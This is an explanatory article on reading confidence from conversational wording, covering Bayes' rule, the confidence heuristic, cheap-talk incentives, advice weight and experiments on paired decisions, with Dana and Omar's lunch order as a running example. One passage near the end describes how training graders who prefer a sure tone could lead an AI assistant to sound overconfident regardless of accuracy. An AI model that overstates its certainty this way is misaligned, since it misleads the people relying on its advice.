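# Inferring confidence from conversational language to weigh human and AI advice

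## What confidence cues are and why text makes them matter

A confidence cue is any feature of a message, or of its delivery, that helps another person judge how sure the sender is. People who make decisions together rely on these cues because they can seldom check each other's knowledge directly. Face to face, they can use voice and facial expression as well as words, but in a text chat they have to rely mostly on the wording. People now also get advice from AI assistants by text chat, and an assistant's wording may not reflect its internal confidence in the same way that a colleague's wording reflects how sure the colleague feels.

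Suppose two colleagues, Dana and Omar, have to order lunches for an open day. Dana types that they'll need maybe 100, though she wasn't there last year. Omar replies that it's definitely 200. They ask an AI assistant, which works through registrations and likely no-shows and estimates 120 without hedging. Dana has to place the order, and she has only the text to help her decide which number to trust. She can't hear whether Omar laughed as he typed "definitely", she doesn't know whether he looked anything up, and the assistant has no face to read.

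### Four links from being sure to deciding well

Confidence here means a person's or system's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, whether or not anyone expresses it. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, use the word in much the same way. For them, confidence concerns a specific choice, while uncertainty covers all the possibilities someone has in mind. A language model, the kind of program behind an AI assistant, generates text from probabilities, so researchers estimate its internal confidence from the probability it assigns to an answer, or from how often it gives the same answer when they repeat the question.

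Expressed confidence is how much certainty the words of a message convey. Perceived confidence is how sure a reader thinks the writer or the AI is. Both differ from accuracy, which is whether an answer is right (or how often, over many answers), and from competence, which is the ability to answer a certain kind of question accurately. Omar may be good at forecasting attendance and still be wrong this time. He may also be confident without being good at it, so *When confidence and competence collide* (2017), a study of chats in the online game StreetCrowd, compared equally competent teammates to identify the language of confidence.

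Between Omar's state of mind and a sensible number of lunches there are four links, and any of them can break while the others hold:

1. From inner confidence to wording. Omar is only half sure, but he types the way he always types, and out comes "definitely".
2. From wording to impression. Omar is nearly certain and writes "I think it's 200" to be polite. Dana takes it for a guess.
3. From impression to weight. Dana can tell that Omar is sure, with good reason, and orders 105 anyway because she prefers her own number.
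4. From weight to outcome. Omar is sure and writes so, Dana understands him and orders 200, and 90 people come.

If an experiment finds that people follow hedged advice less than blunt advice, that is evidence of how wording affects readers, but not that people who hedge are less sure or that ignoring them leads to better decisions. When an adviser is sincerely sure but wrong, judging the adviser's confidence more accurately doesn't help.

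### What text takes away

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) lists eight properties on which media differ, according to a web summary of the chapter by Garden Patch. Text chat lacks visibility and audibility, but it has reviewability (earlier words stay there to reread) and revisability (the sender can change a message before anyone receives it). Revisability matters a good deal for confidence cues, because deleting a "maybe" before sending is much easier than taking back a wobble in the voice.

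A speaker's voice conveys a good deal about how confident they are. Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *From Delays to Densities*, reviewed earlier work and found that confident speakers tend to talk faster and louder, pause less, and let their pitch fall at the end of an utterance, whereas unsure speakers tend to let it rise. Listeners use most of the same features to judge confidence. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, tested how listeners judge a voice when the words have no meaning. They had a computer randomly alter the pitch, loudness and duration of spoken made-up words, and twenty French speakers each heard 880 pairs and picked the version that sounded more certain. Falling pitch sounded more certain, and the same listeners relied on nearly the same pattern when they judged honesty in a separate session.

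In *Cognitive and metacognitive markers of memory retrieval performance in speech prosody*, Wilschut, Sense and van Rijn (2026) tested whether the voice also carries information about whether the speaker is right. Prosody is the melody, rhythm and loudness of speech. The researchers studied 40 students who were learning 35 Lithuanian words. When a Lithuanian word appeared on the screen, the student said the English translation aloud and then moved a slider between "uncertain" and "certain". Confidence here means how sure the student felt about that one answer, not general self-assurance. The researchers analysed 5,186 trials.

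Correct answers were louder (a correlation of 0.12, where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one). Loudness was only half as strongly related to confidence as to accuracy. Pitch was more closely tied to confidence, since answers that ended on a rising pitch came with lower confidence (−0.12) but were only slightly less accurate (−0.04). Speed of articulation was also more closely tied to confidence than to accuracy, but confident students spoke more slowly, which the researchers had not predicted. They suspect that single-word answers leave no room for the hesitations that slow down an unsure speaker in a longer sentence. Of the three statistical models they compared, the best fit was the one in which loudness reflects memory strength, while pitch and speed reflect confidence.

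The voice carried information about both, even though the students were alone with a computer and had nobody to impress. But the correlations were small. The largest, 0.18 between speed and confidence, accounts for about 3% of the variation, and Wilschut and colleagues think such cues are unlikely to stand out in any single utterance. They allow that loudness and pitch may differ partly because English words tend to carry their stress early and their pitch movement at the end. The students' own slider ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.39, far more strongly than any vocal feature did. On these figures, a partner who honestly typed how sure they were would tell the reader more than any one of these vocal features could.

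There is some direct evidence that losing the voice matters less than one might expect. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, studied the confidence heuristic, the rule of following whoever seems surest. They had 39 pairs of students judge the sizes of shapes, giving one member of each pair much better evidence than the other. Some pairs talked face to face, while others sat in separate rooms and exchanged messages on Slack. The better-informed partner prevailed on about 85% of trials overall, with no detectable difference between the channels, although the researchers had expected the face-to-face pairs to do better. The experiment had enough participants to detect only a large effect, so it may have missed a moderate disadvantage of text. Stokes and colleagues presented the uncertainty in weather forecasts in speech, text or charts. People trusted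 speech most but made more rational decisions with text, which suggests that a richer channel can increase trust without improving the decision.

Text only partly removes response time as a cue. A chat shows when a message arrived, but not whether the sender spent the delay thinking or doing something else. In the vocabulary experiment, where nothing else was going on, quicker answers were more often right and came with more confidence. Steyvers and Peters note that people use response time to judge how much confidence to place in someone else, and that a language model judging a person will probably not use such cues in the same way.

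People also seem to draw conclusions from an AI's response time. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that began every reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants rated the replies less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 or 20 (6.09 and 6.11). Of the 140 who noticed a delay, about 31% attributed it to the AI thinking or processing. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), users of a chatbot with a visible "thinking" display likewise took the time as a sign of effort. The experimenters chose the delays in Tan's study in advance, so the wait carried no information about the answer. But the effect was only about a third of a point and trust ratings didn't change, so this is weak evidence that people give slow advice more weight.

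### What text leaves

*Evaluation of a 'virtual' approach to commissioning health research* quotes a health service manager who had chaired an online working group: "All you have is words really on the web page". Words still offer a fair amount of information about confidence. The software in *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) tries to recognise hesitation by supplementing the timing, pitch and loudness of the audio with hedges from the transcript.

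A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025), a study of talk between players of a cooperative game, classes as hedges "probably", "I think" and "it seems like", along with approximators such as "kind of" and self-corrections in mid-sentence. Certainty markers, such as "definitely" or "I'm sure", strengthen a claim. Exact percentages are rarer. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes earlier research in which talking partners seldom gave numbers and preferred phrases like "that was a wild guess". However, Pulford and colleagues noticed some drift towards numbers among their messaging pairs, perhaps because digits are quick to type.

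Questions are also a cue, since a question mark can signal uncertainty just as a hedge does. One of Pulford's pairs agreed on a shape with "A?", then "A", then "Yeah". Text also preserves the order of messages. In both channels, the partner with strong evidence was the first to suggest an answer on 73% of trials.

Reasons and detail are also confidence cues. If Omar adds that last year's lunches ran out at 180, Dana can weigh that fact without guessing at his state of mind, as she would have to if he only said "definitely". Length alone is a poorer guide. Steyvers and Peters report that people take longer AI answers to be more confident even when the model's internal confidence is unchanged.

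Each of these cues reflects more than confidence. *How Reliable Are Multimodal Signals of Conversational State?* (2026), a study of pairs working together remotely, uses hedges, certainty expressions and the share of utterances ending in a question mark as measures of mental load, on the grounds that people hedge more when a task strains them. Dana's "maybe" could mean that she doubts her number or that she is busy with other tasks.

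### Measuring the links

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If Omar makes ten forecasts at 80% confidence each and eight turn out right, he is calibrated. If only six are right he is overconfident, and if all ten are right he is underconfident. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* explains that a person can be good at one and poor at the other. With eight forecasts right, for example, Omar is perfectly calibrated, but he rated all ten at 80%, so his confidence is useless for finding the two that were wrong.

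The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose Dana gives three right answers, with confidence ratings of 90, 70 and 60, and two wrong ones, with ratings of 80 and 50. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one makes six pairs, and the right answer has the higher rating in four of them, so her AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Random ratings would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and an AUC of 1 means that every right answer is rated above every wrong one.

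Her average confidence is 70% and her accuracy 60%, so she is a little overconfident. If she lowered every rating by 30 points, she would be clearly underconfident, but the AUC would stay at 0.67 because the order of the ratings wouldn't change. *Measuring metacognitive performance* describes this insensitivity to a person's general level of confidence as a key advantage of the AUC. But Steyvers and Peters warn that the AUC also depends on how good someone is at the task, so comparing people, or a person and a model, can mislead if their accuracy differs. The score used to compute the AUC can be a confidence rating, a reader's impression, or the output of a program that has processed only the words.

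Advice weight measures how far a person moves towards advice:

advice weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If Dana starts at 100, reads Omar's 200 and orders 130, her advice weight is 30/100, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored him, and 1 means she adopted his number. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.3 as the typical average in earlier studies. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people and found shifts of 32%, 37% and 48% when the description of the adviser suggested low, neutral and high quality. Impressions of an adviser therefore change the weight, but in those studies they came from information about the adviser, such as "novice" or "expert", not from the adviser's wording.

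An average of 0.3 can come from very different behaviour. Love and colleagues point out that someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has the same average as someone who always moves 30% of the way towards it. The ratio is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first answer, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes. If Omar had written 102, a change from 100 to 105 would count as a weight of 2.5, and a change from 100 to 99 as −0.5.

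Advice weight also doesn't show whether the move improved the estimate. Dana's change from 100 to 130 has a weight of 0.3 either way, but it cuts her error from 80 lunches to 50 if 180 people turn up and raises it from 10 to 40 if 90 do. For yes-or-no decisions, where there is no distance to move, researchers look at appropriate reliance, which is how often people accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They need both measures because a person who accepts everything will accept all the right advice but reject none of the wrong advice.

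## What theory says about how much weight a confidence cue deserves

Whether an advice weight of 0.3 is too low or too high depends on how informative the adviser's wording is. If Omar is right far more often when he writes "definitely", Dana should move a long way towards his number when she reads that word. Probability theory provides a way to calculate how far. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, deals with whether Omar has any reason to write "definitely" only when he is sure.

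### Weighing a phrase with Bayes' rule

It's easiest to start with a question that has only two possible answers. Dana needs to know whether the caterer's deadline is today or tomorrow, and to her the two are equally likely. She asks colleague A, who gets 60% of such questions right. A replies that it's today and adds "pretty sure". Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, works with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

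posterior odds = prior odds × P(phrase given right) / P(phrase given wrong)

The prior odds are the odds that A's answer is right before Dana takes the phrase into account, here 60/40, or 1.5. The fraction that follows is the likelihood ratio, which is how often A uses the phrase with right answers divided by how often A uses it with wrong ones. Suppose A writes "pretty sure" with 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The ratio is then 3, the posterior odds are 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, and Dana's belief that A is right should rise from 60% to 82%.

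Colleague B also gets 60% right, but writes "pretty sure" with 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. The ratio is only 1.14, so Dana's belief should rise to 63%. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 answers, A attaches the phrase to 36 right ones and 8 wrong ones, while B attaches it to 48 right ones and 28 wrong ones. Although B uses the phrase with more of the right answers than A does, it is much weaker evidence from B, who uses it nearly as often when wrong. The phrase's AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones is 0.70 for A and 0.55 for B.

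The absence of "pretty sure" is also evidence. When A answers without it, the chance that A is right falls to 43%, so if there are only two possible answers, Dana would do slightly better to choose the other one. When B leaves it out, the chance that B is right falls to 50%. If both write "pretty sure" but A answers "today" and B answers "tomorrow", and their mistakes are independent, the odds are 4.5 to 1.71 in A's favour, which gives A about a 72% chance of being right.

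A speaker's general competence sets the prior odds. A colleague who is right 90% of the time overall and uses "pretty sure" as loosely as B does is right 91% of the time when using it. Dana should trust this colleague's "pretty sure" more than A's, even though the phrase barely raises the chance that the colleague is right.

### Two partners who share their confidence

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, asked how well a pair can do if each partner conveys only how sure they are. Two people watched two brief displays, one of which contained a target with slightly higher contrast, and each decided which display had the target. When they disagreed, they had to settle on a joint answer.

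Each person perceives the true contrast difference plus some random noise. The perceived difference, x, is positive if it favours the second display, and σ is the typical size of the person's noise. A person's sensitivity, s, is how steeply their choices change as the true difference grows, and it is proportional to 1/σ. In the weighted confidence sharing model, the partners share only the ratio x/σ. Someone who perceives a difference of 2 with noise of 1 shares the same ratio as someone who perceives 6 with noise of 3. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014) explain in *Does interaction matter?* that the model assumes both partners turn this ratio into expressed confidence in the same way, and that the pair goes with whoever has the larger ratio.

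The pair's predicted sensitivity follows in four steps:

1. Dividing by σ puts both partners on one scale. Each ratio now has noise of size 1, and its average is the true difference divided by that partner's σ.
2. Following the larger ratio amounts to adding the two and looking at the sign. If one partner has +2 and the other −1.5, the sum is +0.5 and the first partner wins.
3. The averages add up. The noise grows too, but only to √2, because independent errors partly cancel.
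4. Dividing the summed average by the noise gives a pair sensitivity of (s1 + s2)/√2.

Two equally good partners therefore do √2 (about 1.41) times as well together as either does alone. If the stronger partner has sensitivity 1 and the weaker has sensitivity r, the pair beats the stronger partner only when (1 + r)/√2 exceeds 1, which requires r to be greater than √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Below that, the stronger partner would do better to decide alone, even though both report their ratios accurately.

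Bahrami and colleagues compared this model with three others. In one, the partners share only their choices and effectively flip a coin when they disagree. In another, they learn from feedback who is better and follow that person. The last is direct signal sharing, in which each partner passes on x and σ separately, so that the pair can give the less noisy perception more weight. Its predicted sensitivity is √(s1² + s2²), which is never lower than the better partner's. With the stronger partner's sensitivity set at 1, the formulas give these values for the pair:

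| Weaker partner's sensitivity | Coin flip | Follow the better partner | Share confidence | Share signal and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 0.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

Honest confidence can make a pair worse because equal ratios don't deserve equal weight. Suppose the true difference always has the same size, 1, and only its direction is unknown. Bayes' rule then makes the odds of being right e^(2z/σ), where z is the size of the ratio a partner shares and σ is that partner's noise. A ratio of 1 means an 88% chance of being right for a partner with noise of 1, but only 60% for a partner with noise of 5. A pair that treats the two alike makes the mistake Dana would make if she gave "pretty sure" the same weight from A and from B. If the partners knew each other's sensitivity,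 they could multiply each ratio by it and do as well as if they shared their signals directly. A partner's track record is therefore most valuable when the two differ a lot in ability.

Only the confidence-sharing model was consistent with the pairs' decisions across the experiments, though Bahrami and colleagues say the pairs may have shared more information than their confidence alone and used it badly. In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021) found that the same formula fitted pairs who could communicate only by feeling the force of each other's hand movements.

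The rule behind direct signal sharing also gives the ideal advice weight for a number. If Dana's and Omar's errors are independent and neither leans high or low, she should set

advice weight = (her typical error)² / ((her typical error)² + (his typical error)²)

Suppose her estimates are typically off by 40 lunches, and Omar's by 20 when he writes "definitely" and by 60 when he writes "maybe". The right weights on his estimates are then 0.8 and 0.31. The usual average weight of about 0.3 would suit his hedged estimates but be far too low for his confident ones.

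Colleagues express their confidence in words rather than ratios, and one person's "fairly sure" may stand for the same ratio as another's "certain". Bang and colleagues call this the mapping problem. One remedy is for Dana to compare Omar's tone today with his usual tone. This helps if they are about equally good at the task but talk differently. But if Omar usually sounds surer because he usually knows more, the correction discards useful information. In Bang and colleagues' data, it slightly harmed pairs of unequal ability.

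### The confidence heuristic

Bayes' rule requires records that few people keep, but the confidence heuristic, which means following whoever seems surest, can be used without them. J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen introduced it in 1995 as a purely theoretical proposal, and Pulford and colleagues set out its assumptions. Two people want the same outcome and need to agree on it, but one has better information and they can't share what they know directly. By a social norm, people express confidence in proportion to how sure they are, and listeners find confident messages more persuasive. Thomas and McFadyen proved that under these conditions the heuristic reliably leads the pair to the best choice for both.

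Shared interests matter because they remove the motive to bluff. Suppose Omar is 55% sure that the deadline is today, while Dana, who has seen an old invoice, is 80% sure that it's tomorrow. If both are honest, they go with Dana's answer. Her evidence alone gives it an 80% chance of being right, and Omar's weaker evidence for today, if independent of hers, lowers that only to about 77%. If Omar instead types "definitely today" and wins, they give up the better-supported answer, and he shares the loss if today is wrong. Omar therefore does best by being honest if Dana follows the surer partner, and Dana does best by following the surer partner if Omar is honest.

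That makes honest confidence stable but not inevitable. Game theorists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that nobody can verify and that don't themselves affect anyone's payoff. Cheap-talk games also have a "babbling" outcome, in which messages carry no information. If Dana ignores Omar's tone, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, and if he chooses them carelessly, she is right to ignore his tone. Shared interests make honest confidence possible, but something like the social norm is needed to bring it about.

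The heuristic is also meant for two people, and in a larger group the surest person can be the wrong one to follow. *Asynchrony rescues statistically optimal group decisions from information cascades through emergent leaders* treats confidence as the logarithm of the odds of being right, which lets a group add up the confidence on each side, or equivalently multiply the odds. Suppose one colleague is 85% sure of today and two others are each 75% sure of tomorrow. The odds are 5.7 for today and 3 × 3 = 9 for tomorrow, so the group should choose tomorrow, with a 61% chance of being right. This assumes that the two colleagues reached their views separately. If both had relied on the same email, their agreement would count only once, and today would be the better choice, at 65%. The paper calls adding up confidence in this way "naive" because it neglects such correlations.

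Pulford and colleagues expect the heuristic to matter most when people can't easily put their reasons into words, such as when they judge the size of a shape.

### What keeps "definitely" honest

When interests diverge, a penalty for confident error can do some of the work of a shared goal. This mechanism is separate from the one Thomas and McFadyen relied on. Suppose that sounding sure earns Omar extra influence worth 1 point to him, and that it costs him 4 points if people notice that he was sure and wrong. Writing "definitely" pays when

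1 > P(he is wrong) × P(people notice) × 4

If people always notice his errors, he gains by writing "definitely" only when he is more than 75% sure, so Dana can learn something from the word. If they notice one error in four, his expected penalty stays below 1 point unless he is certain to be wrong. He then gains by writing "definitely" almost regardless of what he knows, which makes the word worthless to Dana.

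This is the difference between cheap talk and what economists call signalling. A signal is credible when people who lack the quality it is meant to show stand to lose more by sending it. "Definitely" takes no more effort to type than "maybe", but when being wrong carries a penalty, someone who is unsure risks more by typing it. The penalty depends on listeners who check. Pulford and colleagues describe earlier research in which people took confidence as a sign of accuracy until feedback showed that a speaker was poorly calibrated, then changed their minds about the speaker. A chat log makes checking easier, since Omar can't later deny having written the word.

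If confident errors are penalized but confident success earns no reward, a cautious person can avoid the penalty by hedging everything. A scoring rule that makes the honest probability the best one to state fixes this. Under the quadratic rule, a person states a probability and loses the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who is 70% sure has the lowest expected loss, 0.21, when they state 70%. Stating 50% raises it to 0.25, and stating 100% raises it to 0.30.

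Reputation is a cruder incentive and can distort advice. Kawamura (2015), in *Confidence and competence in communication*, discusses models of "reputational cheap talk", in which advisers who want to look competent shade their reports towards what the audience already expects. If everyone expects about 100 guests and Omar has good evidence for 200, saying 130 is a safer way for him to look competent than saying 200.

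Kawamura's own model shows that good intentions aren't sufficient either. It extends the standard cheap-talk model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, to an adviser and a listener who disagree about how good the adviser's information is and both know that they disagree. Suppose attendance could be anything from 0 to 200, and Dana would order 100 lunches without advice. Omar's information points to 180. He thinks it has a 90% chance of being exactly right and a 10% chance of being worthless, so he wants her to order 0.9 × 180 + 0.1 × 100 = 172. Dana thinks it has only a 50% chance of being right, so she would order 140 if he reported 180. Both want the right number of lunches, but Omar has a reason to exaggerate. Even if he reported 200, she would order only 150, so he would report 200 whenever his information pointed to anything above about 156, which makes his most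 extreme report his least precise.

An underconfident adviser has the opposite incentive. If Omar thought there was only a 30% chance that his information was right, he would want an order of 124, and he could get it by reporting 148. This incentive makes moderate messages vague. Kawamura finds that a listener may learn more from a severely underconfident adviser by allowing only "yes" or "no", because the adviser would choose "I'm not sure" most of the time if it were available. Such an adviser may also prefer to say nothing, so silence in a group chat is poor evidence of ignorance.

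In this model, slight overconfidence lets the adviser convey more information if he also has a moderate bias, for instance because he would always like a somewhat larger order than Dana would.

### Rivals, strangers and AI assistants

Rivals fail the first condition, so neither "definitely" nor "maybe" deserves its usual weight when a rival says it. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years. The dealer probably knows more than the buyer, but the buyer has no reason to treat the confidence as honest. A rival can also gain by sounding less sure than they are. *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* used a game in which two players each choose a shape. Each gets 30 points if both are right, but if only one is right, that player gets 60 and the other gets 10 or nothing. The better-informed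 player therefore gains if the partner distrusts good information, and such players held back the right answer at first on about a third of trials.

Competition for influence is subtler, because the client and the adviser may both want the client to do well. *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) uses a game-theoretic analysis to show that advisers benefit from giving misleading advice when the client is ignoring them. This fits the calculation about "definitely", because an adviser without influence has little to lose from being wrong.

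With strangers, interests may be perfectly aligned, and the difficulty is mostly that the listener doesn't know how they express confidence. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* cites numerous studies in which the same expression of confidence, in words or in numbers, stood for very different degrees of uncertainty in different people. If Dana thinks a new colleague is equally likely to be like A or like B, she should average their habits. The phrase then accompanies 70% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, so her belief should rise from 60% to 70%. That is a reasonable first guess, but it is too low if the colleague resembles A and too high if the colleague resembles B. A stranger she will never meet again also has less to lose from being confidently wrong.

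An AI assistant has no career to protect, so if Dana orders 120 lunches on its advice and 200 people turn up, nothing in the chat penalizes it. The company that makes it may lose a customer, but that loss would come slowly and be only loosely tied to one unhedged sentence. The social norm also gives little assurance, because the assistant's way of writing comes from training. A developer could build the penalty into training with something like the quadratic rule. But if the people or programs that grade answers during training prefer a sure tone whether or not the answer is right, training will instead encourage overconfidence.

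The assistant's wording can still deserve weight, because Bayes' rule does not depend on motives. A smoke alarm has no reputation, but people are right to heed it because it sounds more often when there is smoke than when there isn't. Similarly, an assistant's "probably" is informative if answers containing it are wrong more often than unhedged answers, whatever the cause. In one respect the ratio is easier to establish for an assistant than for Omar, because researchers can ask the same system thousands of questions and count the errors. The result holds only for that version and for similar questions, and two colleagues who consult the same assistant do not get two independent opinions.

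Mathematics can show that following the surer partner works when the partners share a goal, report honestly and don't differ too much in ability, but finding out whether a particular pair meets those conditions takes data. Someone has to collect answers along with the words that came with them, check which answers were right, and see whether "pretty sure" accompanies wrong answers as often as it does for B.

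## Experiments in which people weigh each other's stated confidence

Psychologists have mostly collected such data in laboratories, where they can give two people the same question, record who was right, and compare how sure each claimed to be. Many of these experiments use the same visual task, because it lets researchers measure each person's ability separately from the pair's.

### The two-display task

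In the version that Bahrami and colleagues used, two people sit in the same room, each with their own screen. A trial goes like this:

1. Both screens show six striped patches in a ring for 85 milliseconds and then, after a pause, six more. In one of the two displays, one patch has slightly higher contrast than the rest.
2. Each person privately chooses the first or the second display.
3. The computer reveals both choices. If they differ, the two people talk for as long as they like and settle on a joint answer.
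4. The computer tells them which display was correct.

After a few hundred trials, the researchers compared each pair's sensitivity with that of its members. In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had roughly similar ability did better than their better member alone. In the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one person's screen, to both or to neither. The 11 pairs did better than their better member when both had the same amount of noise, but not when only one had it. When the weaker partner's sensitivity was less than about 0.4 of the stronger partner's, most pairs did worse than the stronger partner alone, as the confidence-sharing formula predicts.

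Two further experiments separated the effects of talking and feedback. In one, 14 pairs could see each other's choices and learn who had been right, but they couldn't talk, and the computer picked one of them at random to settle each disagreement. These pairs did no better than their better member. In the other, 11 pairs could talk but never found out who had been right, and they outperformed their better member. So something in the conversation helped pairs pick the right answer on a given trial, and knowing a partner's track record didn't provide the same benefit.

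Confidence is a plausible explanation, but Bahrami and colleagues inferred its role from how well a formula fit their data, not from what people said. Such fits can't always distinguish between explanations. In *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, pairs placed bets on their joint answers, and four different rules for combining the partners' confidence explained the joint choices equally well. The rules differed only in the size of the bets they predicted.

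### Whether picking the surer answer is enough

The Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* raises a more basic objection. Taking the more confident of two answers from people who never work together produces the same benefit, so the benefit may be a statistical effect that requires no interaction.

Bang and colleagues tested this on 29 real pairs of male friends. Each man chose a display and marked his confidence on a five-step scale, and then both saw each other's marks. When they disagreed, one of them gave the joint answer. In 15 pairs he could talk to his partner first, and in the other 14 he had only the marks. The researchers calculated how well each pair would have done by always choosing the answer given with more confidence, after adjusting for differences in how the two men used the scale.

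The rule beat the better partner only in pairs where the weaker partner's sensitivity was more than about 0.6 times the stronger one's. It did as well as the pairs' own joint decisions when that ratio was above 0.8, but worse when it was below. The pairs seem to have judged whose confidence to trust, because they tended to side with the partner whose confidence better separated his right answers from his wrong ones. That difference between partners explained about 30% of the variation in who prevailed. Taking the faster answer worked much worse than taking the more confident one and beat the better partner in only five pairs, although a programming error had corrupted some of the response times.

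Pairs who only saw each other's marks did about as well as pairs who also talked, so this isn't evidence that people need to talk. All the pairs were told the correct answer after every trial, which let them learn how far to trust a partner's "5". People in ordinary jobs get such feedback much less often, but it may not be essential, because Bang and colleagues cite another experiment in which feedback only made the benefit appear sooner.

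### Finding a common vocabulary

Fusaroli, Bahrami and colleagues (2012), in *Coming to Terms*, transcribed the conversations of 16 pairs doing the two-display task and coded every spontaneous expression of confidence, such as "I think I saw something" (method described in Abney, Dale and colleagues, 2014, *Joint perceptual decision-making*). They found 35 types of expression, some built around "see" and others around "sure".

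They then measured local alignment, the chance that one partner used an expression if the other had used it in the previous joint decision. They also measured global convergence, the share of a pair's confidence expressions that belonged to the type it used most. For example, if 60 of a pair's 100 expressions were variants of "sure", its convergence was 60%.

Copying a partner's language in general did not help, and Abney and colleagues report that it was associated with worse joint performance. Alignment on confidence expressions was associated with better performance, and pairs that kept to a shared set of expressions gained the most. A shared vocabulary probably helps solve the mapping problem because "very sure" clearly outranks "slightly sure", whereas it's hard to say whether "pretty sure" outranks "I saw something". But this is a correlation across 16 pairs who chose their own vocabularies,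 so pairs who cooperated well for some other reason may also have settled into common phrases.

The evidence so far doesn't show that percentages work better than words, even though they offer a common scale. *The Metacognitive Sensitivity of Verbal Expressions of Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, a preprint from May 2026, compares phrases such as "very likely" with numbers such as "80% certainty". Participants' phrases separated their right choices from their wrong ones more reliably than their numbers did. But when participants could revise their answers after learning a partner's choice and confidence, the two formats supported accurate revisions equally well. Either the phrases' advantage was too small to affect the revisions, or participants failed to use it.

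Asking people to rate their confidence may even interfere with their conversation. *Learning to Make Collective Decisions* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2013) reports that pairs who only talked did better than pairs who talked and also rated their confidence. Pairs who only exchanged ratings had no advantage either. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, had reason to think that a simple visual scale might instead avoid misunderstandings, because speakers tend to overestimate how clear they are and listeners tend to interpret a message from their own point of view.

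Mahmoodi and colleagues reanalysed the ratings from 29 of these pairs and found that people became more confident during the session without becoming more accurate. Pairs who talked gave higher ratings than pairs who exchanged only ratings. A program that learned to combine two partners' ratings did as well as the ratings-only pairs did themselves, but it gained nothing from the ratings of the pairs who talked. Those pairs still made better joint decisions than their better member, so they may have been discounting each other's inflated confidence.

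### Confidence matching

Partners who repeatedly see each other's confidence tend to become more alike in how confident they claim to be. Researchers call this confidence matching. It is useful when partners go with whoever is more confident. If Dana's ratings run from 50% to 70% and Omar's from 80% to 100%, they will follow Omar every time. Once both use the same range, either of them can be the more confident one, depending on the question.

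Dan Bang's team described confidence matching in 2017, in an experiment where the computer automatically took the surer partner's answer. Matching gave the best joint accuracy when the partners were about equally able, and smaller gains when they weren't. It can lower joint accuracy when one partner has good reason to be more confident. Suppose Omar is right 90% of the time and Dana 60%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 54% of questions, and they disagree on 42%. If matching leaves each of them winning half of the disagreements at random, the pair is right 54% + 21% = 75% of the time, compared with 90% for Omar alone. This case is extreme because people's confidence usually carries some information about which answer is right. But Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* (2025), cite evidence of an "equality bias", a preference for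 balanced influence, which would push unequal partners in this direction.

People also differ in how confident they are in general. Matthew Blanchard and colleagues studied this in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026). They screened 1,189 people and formed 105 pairs of psychology students. Each pair had two habitually confident partners, two habitually unconfident partners, or one of each. The students met on Zoom and answered general knowledge questions with two options, first alone and then again. Before the second answer, they saw their partner's answer and percentage for five seconds, talked and agreed on a joint answer, or had no contact. The table gives the gain in accuracy from the first answer to the second, in percentage points.

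| Pair | Saw partner's answer and percentage | Talked |
|---|---|---|
| Both low in trait confidence | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| One low, one high | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Both high | 5.9 | 10.4 |

When at least one partner was habitually confident, talking helped more than seeing a number. For two unconfident partners, the difference was small enough to be chance. Blanchard and colleagues suspect that confident people tend to disregard a number on a screen but have to reconsider when a partner questions them and the two must agree.

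Partners quickly matched each other's confidence in both formats. The gap in their confidence shrank by 6.8 points after they saw each other's percentages and by 5.8 points after they talked, compared with 0.3 points when they had no contact. But matching didn't explain why talking helped, since the pairs who matched more when they talked did not gain significantly more accuracy. Among pairs who saw percentages, those who matched more did gain more accuracy in two of the three groups, but this link was no clearer than among pairs who had no contact. Partners who talked could also give reasons, which may have mattered more than how sure they sounded.

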